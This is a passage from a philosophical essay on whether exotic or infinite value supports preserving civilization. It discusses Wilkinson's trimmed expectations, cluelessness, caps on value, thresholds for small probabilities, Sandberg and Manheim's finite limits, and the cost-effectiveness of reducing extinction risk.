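The value is the limit of ∫ *v*(*P*) d*P* from ε to 1 − ε as ε approaches zero, where *v*(*P*) is the outcome a fraction *P* of the way along the line. A balanced future is worth zero because its gains and losses match at every step. To compare two lopsided futures, Wilkinson takes the differences used in Relative Expectation Theory and trims them in the same way.

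One objection is that the equal trimming is arbitrary. Wilkinson answers that only equal trimming always gives a symmetric gamble the value at its center. The theory also violates Independence, the principle that if one option is better than another, it stays better when we mix each with the same third option in the same proportions. This is a serious drawback, though Wilkinson notes that any rival that satisfies Independence must give up some other very plausible condition.

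On this theory, making extinction less likely is good if the future leans good, worthless if it is exactly balanced, and harmful if it leans bad. This resembles the earlier test of whether survivors are more likely to use an exotic opportunity well or badly. Improving the lives of whoever survives is good in all three cases, even according to Relative Expectation Theory. The advice to grow wiser therefore requires weaker assumptions than the advice to survive.

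The repair also brings back something close to fanaticism. If the future looks good on balance, a slight increase in the chance of survival is better than any finite benefit to people alive today. Wilkinson adds that reality may be too complicated even for his theory. In that case, he thinks there may be a compelling argument for caring about risk itself and giving extreme outcomes less than proportional weight.

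### Not knowing which effects are good

If you help a stranger across a road, the delay affects whom they meet later and eventually who is born, so your help might lead to the birth of a tyrant or a great doctor. You have no more reason to expect one than the other, and it seems fair to ignore both. The philosopher Hilary Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. In complex cluelessness, we have specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects, but no idea how to weigh them.

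Preserving civilization looks like a case of the complex kind. Survivors might relieve suffering elsewhere in the universe or spread it, and they might create happy universes or miserable ones. In the simple model above, the value of survival depends on *w* − *b*, the chance that a mature civilization uses an exotic opportunity well minus the chance that it uses it badly. If the evidence can only narrow *w* to between 5% and 15% and *b* to between 2% and 20%, the difference could be anywhere from −15 to +13 percentage points.

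On a common view about such imprecise probabilities, one option is better than another only if it does better on every estimate in the range. Here the range includes both large gains and large losses, so preserving civilization is neither better nor worse than doing nothing. They aren't equally good either, because a small improvement to one wouldn't make it the better option. If the same project also added 0.1 percentage points to the chance of good use, the range would still include large gains and large losses.

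Appealing to option value doesn't help, because that value depends on whether survivors will learn the right things and act on them, which is part of what we couldn't estimate.

In 2025, DiGiovanni made the problem harder with his work on unawareness, the fact that we have never thought of many of the possibilities that matter. We can't assign a sensible probability to an outcome we can't describe, and if we group all such outcomes under "other", we still don't know whether they are good or bad on balance. A century ago, few people could have named any of the exotic hypotheses on today's list except the afterlife. If the list changes as much in the next century, it may not yet include the most important effect of preserving civilization.

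One response is to discount distant effects because we know less about them. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (Tarsney 2023) compares efforts to help the present with efforts to help the distant future, using two simple models in which predictable differences are harder to make further into the future. The results are mixed. This kind of discount addresses the worry that our influence fades with time, but not the worry that we can't tell whether our influence is good or bad, because discounting an effect doesn't change its sign.

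A better reply separates surviving from growing wiser. Suppose a project adds one percentage point to *w* and takes one from *b*. Then *w* − *b* rises by two points whatever our estimates of *w* and *b*, so the project is better even for someone who has no idea whether survival is good. We may still doubt that any real project does this, since a grant for moral philosophy could produce the argument that persuades somebody to build a terrible universe. But this doubt is narrower, and people can gather evidence about it by studying which institutions notice their own mistakes and which forms of debate lead people to change their minds.

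People who are clueless about exotic value can also base their decisions on the effects they do understand. A nuclear war would kill enormous numbers of people, and they can want to prevent it without having a view about baby universes. Deciding this way means setting aside effects that might be far larger, which a strict impartial consequentialist may refuse to do. It also gives up the appeal to convergence, because the exotic hypotheses no longer supply any reason for the decision.

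### A ceiling on value

People who reject fanaticism often do so by capping how much any outcome can count. Suppose early extinction counts as 0, a long and happy future as 0.99, and nothing can count for more than 1. Infinite bliss is then at most 0.01 better than the long and happy future, so a one-in-a-million chance of upgrading that future to infinite bliss adds at most 10⁻⁸.

In *Against anti‐fanaticism*, Tarsney shows that a ceiling can strengthen the case for preventing extinction. If humanity will probably survive and do well, saving a life today will probably improve a world that is already near the ceiling, where each improvement counts for very little. Suppose, using invented numbers, that saving a life adds 10⁻⁸ if humanity soon dies out, but only 10⁻¹² if it has a long and happy future. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a hundred million would instead add about 10⁻⁸.

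| Existing risk of extinction | Saving one life | Lowering the risk by one in a hundred million | Advantage of lowering the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 10⁻⁹ | About 10⁻⁸ | About 10 times |
| 0.1% | About 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | About 10⁻⁸ | About 900 times |

Preventing extinction has a larger advantage when humanity is already safer. People who accept a ceiling can therefore still give survival a high priority, and exotic value adds almost nothing to their reasons for doing so.

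The ceiling has a moral drawback. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, cites Bradley Monton's objection that we can always imagine more orphans who need help, and whose well-being matters just as much as that of the orphans already counted. A ceiling makes the additional orphans count for less because other people are doing well. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, it may also bring back a kind of paralysis, because other civilizations may already have brought the total so close to the limit that nothing we do makes a noticeable difference.

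Baker also points out that the ceiling protects only people who are certain of it. Anyone who gives a little credence to a moral theory without a ceiling, and maximizes expected value across moral theories, is open to the argument that Bentham's Bulldog makes with the three offers. Baker instead concludes that this way of handling moral uncertainty is less plausible than its defenders think.

### Ignoring small probabilities

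Another way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore any possibility whose probability is below some threshold, such as one in a million. Tarsney traces the idea back at least to a letter that Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1714. The simplest version fails in a lottery with ten million equally likely results, because each result falls below the threshold and a person who followed the rule would have to ignore all of them. Defenders have proposed more careful versions, including one that ignores only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes.

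None of this gives much reason to neglect extinction, because the probability of survival is not small. Tarsney compares reducing extinction risk to voting in an election. Your candidate might have a 50% chance of winning, even though your vote raises that chance only very slightly. If a million donors each lower the risk of extinction by one in a billion, together they lower it by one in a thousand, so it would be odd for each of them to treat the effort as worthless.

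Someone might prefer a stricter rule that also ignores tiny changes in probability. Tarsney proves that such a rule leads to circular preferences. Suppose the rule always ranks a certain gain of one happy year above moving 1% of the probability from a worse outcome to a better one, however much better. Imagine a wheel with 100 equal sections, each of which promises 101 happy years. Someone offers a trade that adds one year to every section but removes 101 years from the first. A follower of the rule accepts, because every section gains a year and the loss affects only 1% of the probability. The next trade adds one year to every section and removes 101 from the second, and so on around the wheel. After 100 trades, every section has gained 100 years and lost 101. The person has accepted each trade as an improvement, yet has gone from a guaranteed 101 years to a guaranteed 100.

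Tarsney doesn't conclude that everyone should be a fanatic. He suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should allow that in some choices neither option is preferable. This suggestion resembles the response to complex cluelessness.

The threshold excludes some exotic hypotheses but not others. If endless computation has a one in 10²⁰ chance of being possible, it is excluded. Acausal influence might be too likely to exclude. Carlsmith thinks an infinite universe is at least plausible and guesses that some acausal decision theory is correct. Someone who agrees with him can't dismiss infinite value by ignoring small probabilities.

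### A finite amount of achievable value

If no act could achieve infinite value, the most extreme problems would disappear. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, argue that no act can, unless current physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways. By their figures, the accelerating expansion of the universe limits our reach to about 14.5 billion light-years, and any civilization within that region will eventually run out of usable matter and energy.

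An economic example shows how restrictive such limits are. If the world economy grew 2% a year, it would be 10⁸⁶⁰ times its present size in 100,000 years. People could not spread far beyond our galaxy in that time. Even if they instantly turned all the galaxy's mass into human beings, each producing as much every year as the whole world does now, the average return on today's investments would be only about 0.1% a year.

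A finite region can contain only a finite number of arrangements of matter, so if we rank them all, the best is a finite number of steps above the worst. Sandberg and Manheim apply this even to people who think one good is infinitely more important than another. Someone might insist that no number of bananas is worth a human life. The galaxy has enough mass for about 2 × 10⁴³ bananas, so we can describe this person's choices by giving a life the finite value of 2 × 10⁴³ + 1 bananas, which is more than any pile that could exist.

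They also argue that, when making choices, you should ignore any event so improbable that no possible evidence could convince you it had happened. But the limit they suggest for the strength of evidence is the number of possible quantum states of the visible universe, a number with more than 10¹²² digits. A 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance is far above the threshold this implies, so the argument doesn't exclude Wilkinson's bet on positronium research.

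The larger weakness is that the hypotheses about endless computers and new universes already assume that current physics is incomplete. Sandberg and Manheim concede that any chance of an error in their argument brings infinite expected value back. They suggest several ways to limit the effect of this, such as not requiring risk neutrality when the gamble is a single, unrepeatable one about the laws of nature. Someone could go further and give infinite value a probability of exactly zero, but then no evidence could change their mind.

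Accepting the finite limit hardly weakens the case for preserving civilization because, as Sandberg and Manheim stress, the limit allows far more value than people now imagine. The case becomes roughly the ordinary longtermist argument, which relies on a large but finite number of future lives. A finite limit also doesn't refute finite fanaticism, since a tiny chance of filling the reachable universe with happy people could still outweigh a certain benefit today.

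### Reasons to preserve civilization without exotic value

Exotic hypotheses may support preserving civilization, but preserving it could be wise even if all of them were false. The two claims are easy to confuse because people who defend the convergence claim end up recommending things that already sounded sensible. The fact that the advice is sensible is not evidence that infinite value supports it, and a flaw in the theory of infinite value does not show that the advice is bad.

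The difference affects how much to spend. Suppose a project would lower the risk of human extinction by one in a million. With about 8 billion people alive, it would save 8,000 of them in expectation. If another charity can save a life for $5,000, the project is the better choice if it costs less than $40 million, even for a donor who cares only about people living today. A donor who also counts ten future generations of the same size could pay up to $440 million.

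A fanatic would pay far more than either donor. If infinite worlds cannot be ranked, or if tiny probabilities deserve no weight, the $30 million project is still a good one, but a project that costs $10 billion for the same reduction in risk needs some other justification, such as a much larger number of future generations.
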